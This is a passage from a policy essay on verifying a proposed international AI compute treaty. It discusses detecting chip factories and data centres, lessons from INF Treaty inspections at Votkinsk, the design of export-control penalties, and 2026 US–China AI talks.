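Chip factories are the easiest part of the system to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if less advanced chips become good enough for a violation, but even then a factory should be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

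However, a country would not need a secret factory if it could divert chips from a known one. In Epoch AI's example, about 18 per cent of the dies made for the 910C work. At that rate, 500 chips would take fewer than 100 wafers, and China's advanced factories process thousands of wafers a month even on low estimates. Only someone inside the factory could notice that 100 wafers were missing, although a satellite can show that the factory exists.

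Huawei's chips are inefficient, which makes data centres that use them easier for inspectors to find. If each 910C needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the system around it, 100,000 of them would draw 150 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find data centres at about 10 megawatts. A hidden site just below that level could hold about 6,700 of the chips, which would reach the draft treaty's limit in about a week. Nvidia's H100s could reach it in about four days with the same power. The draft treaty would ban research into more efficient chips partly because they make a data centre easier to conceal.

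But a factor of two helps little when the limit is so low. The 500-chip cluster would draw only about 0.75 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would have to look for the cluster among thousands of similar sites, and it might be in a building not labelled a data centre.

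China's chip industry also depends on foreign suppliers more than the argument assumes. It still uses Dutch machines, German lenses and Japanese coatings, so those suppliers can see part of what it buys, and Beijing has something to lose if they stop selling. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for Chinese DUV machines is right, this dependence could last into the mid-2030s. But the other members would struggle to use the same trade as both a penalty and a source of information, because withdrawing the engineers who service SMIC's machines would also end those engineers' visits to its factories.

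### What inspectors did at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union did not supply each other's missile industries, yet they verified treaties that limited their missiles. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see inside a sealed container leaving a factory.

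The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and added on-site inspectors. From 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, roughly 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike from the outside, so the Soviet Union might have passed off a banned missile as a permitted one.

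The Americans watched the plant's fence and exits and measured or weighed any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, but they had no right to roam the plant. From 1990 they could also X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, and each year they could choose eight canisters for the Soviets to open. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing II. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the two governments had to settle how the machine would be used. Inspections nevertheless continued until 2001, the full 13 years the treaty allowed.

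For the first six of those years, CoCom still restricted what the Soviet Union could buy. The two governments signed the treaty months after members of Congress smashed Toshiba products outside the Capitol. A country can therefore admit its rival's arms inspectors while the rival denies it technology.

Consent evidently mattered more than shared supply. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to agree, because the treaty removed American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes and let Soviet inspectors watch an American factory. An AI agreement could offer China a similar exchange. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, so the ability to check that they had stopped large training runs might be worth more to Beijing than buying American chips.

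The methods used at Votkinsk would be much less useful for chips. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, and finding a single new one would have proved a violation. An AI agreement would allow millions of chips, so inspectors would have to count them inside the factory. A secret training run also has no equivalent of the flight tests that missile developers need and other countries can observe. In 2014, 13 years after the INF Treaty's inspections ended, Washington accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned.

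### Denial before an agreement, outside it and after a breach

Export controls imposed before any agreement give a country the strongest reason to build alone, because it has no agreed way to get them lifted. They also weaken the imposing country's position in later talks, since access to foreign chips is a weaker incentive for a country that has learned to make its own. But the controls leave inspectors with fewer chips to find. With unrestricted access to memory and EUV machines, Huawei could make far more accelerators than it does now, and an agreement would have to account for all of them.

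A country denied chips because it has not joined an agreement can end the denial by joining. The draft treaty would let members make and own AI chips under supervision, while non-members that made or owned them would risk action by other countries. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the proposal leaves open the option of banning this too. Renting would let them use AI without building a chip industry and keep their work where inspectors could see it.

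The treaty's restrictions on non-members go well beyond AI, however. Members would need permission to sell them any chip made at 28 nanometres or below, which includes many of the chips in phones and computers. Even a country with no interest in advanced AI would then have a reason to support its own chip industry.

Denial as a penalty comes after inspectors have worked in the country, and it can end once the country corrects the breach. The country's reason to build alone depends on whether it believes its suppliers will resume sales. But the threat of denial can do harm even if nobody breaks the agreement. By Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's reasoning, any member that relied on imported chips would have a motive to invest in domestic alternatives from the day it joined.

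The draft treaty includes rules meant to limit such preparations. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent, and the council could cap annual production of AI chips. These rules could stop Saudi Arabia from building an industry and then leaving the treaty. They would restrict China's existing factories much less, because the council could not cap China's output unless China agreed.

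### Penalties that keep inspectors in place

An agreement could begin with penalties that give inspectors more access, and extra monitoring comes first in the draft treaty's list. If that failed, members could delay shipments of new chips, then withhold memory, and stop servicing chipmaking machines only after the most serious breaches. Suppliers can resume shipments of chips and memory fairly quickly, so withholding them works as a temporary penalty. A long ban on machines gives the penalized country time and motive to replace them.

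Even a well-designed cut-off would work too slowly to interrupt a breach, though it might deter one or punish one afterwards. The chips the country already had would keep running, and 100,000 Ascends could finish a banned training run before the other members had agreed on a response. The draft treaty gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

The country being cut off also has to believe that the cut-off is temporary. Under the draft treaty, a government that uses sabotage or military action must publicly state what would make it stop, and the same rule would suit chip denial. Washington's reversal over Nvidia's H20 chip, made partly to obtain magnets, is an example of what to avoid, because Chinese buyers could learn nothing from it about how to keep their supply.

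Suppliers could instead offer goods in exchange for inspection, as Western governments did with Soviet computers and as Belfield proposes for AI chips. This works only while the buyer wants the goods. Beijing is unlikely to open its data centres in return for H200s that it is already turning away. It would be more interested in EUV machines, but it could keep using those for years after leaving the agreement. Renting out computing power avoids this problem, because the owner keeps the chips and can end access at once.

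Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute, checks on who uses advanced AI through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask the models to do. A country would find it harder to get around all of these than any one of them. But the cloud checks and user restrictions only work on people who depend on someone else's data centres or models, and China has its own data centres and models.

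For China, the most promising design is to make inspection of domestic chip factories a condition of membership, separate from trade. Inspectors would count chips at SMIC whether or not China was buying any from Nvidia, and other members would open their own factories on the same terms. If China broke a training limit, it would lose chip imports but would still have to admit inspectors. It would also keep its right to inspect American data centres unless it expelled inspectors itself. Washington might find this hard to accept, since it would have to let Chinese inspectors in while punishing China.

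The draft treaty's rules for inspecting suspicious sites would need to change too. They allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but either the United States or China could veto any of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

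According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the United States and China agreed during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

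US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

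Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. They talked for an hour and were friendly in public, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, Trump had already been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

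The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that American attempts to hold China back have blocked, and will keep blocking, an international system for AI safety. The 2026 talks suggest that this claim is overstated. The two governments set up their dialogue while the chip controls were in force, and their leaders kept meeting after Washington tightened them. However, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the relationship.

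The governments' agreement was also fairly easy to accept. Either side can report an incident or describe how it tests models without revealing how many chips it has. But inspectors inside SMIC would learn its yields, its suppliers and which foreign parts it could not replace, and Washington could use that information to choose its next export controls. The American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant and learned much less about how it worked. Before China let inspectors count chips inside its factories, it would probably want a guarantee that Washington would not use their findings to tighten the controls.
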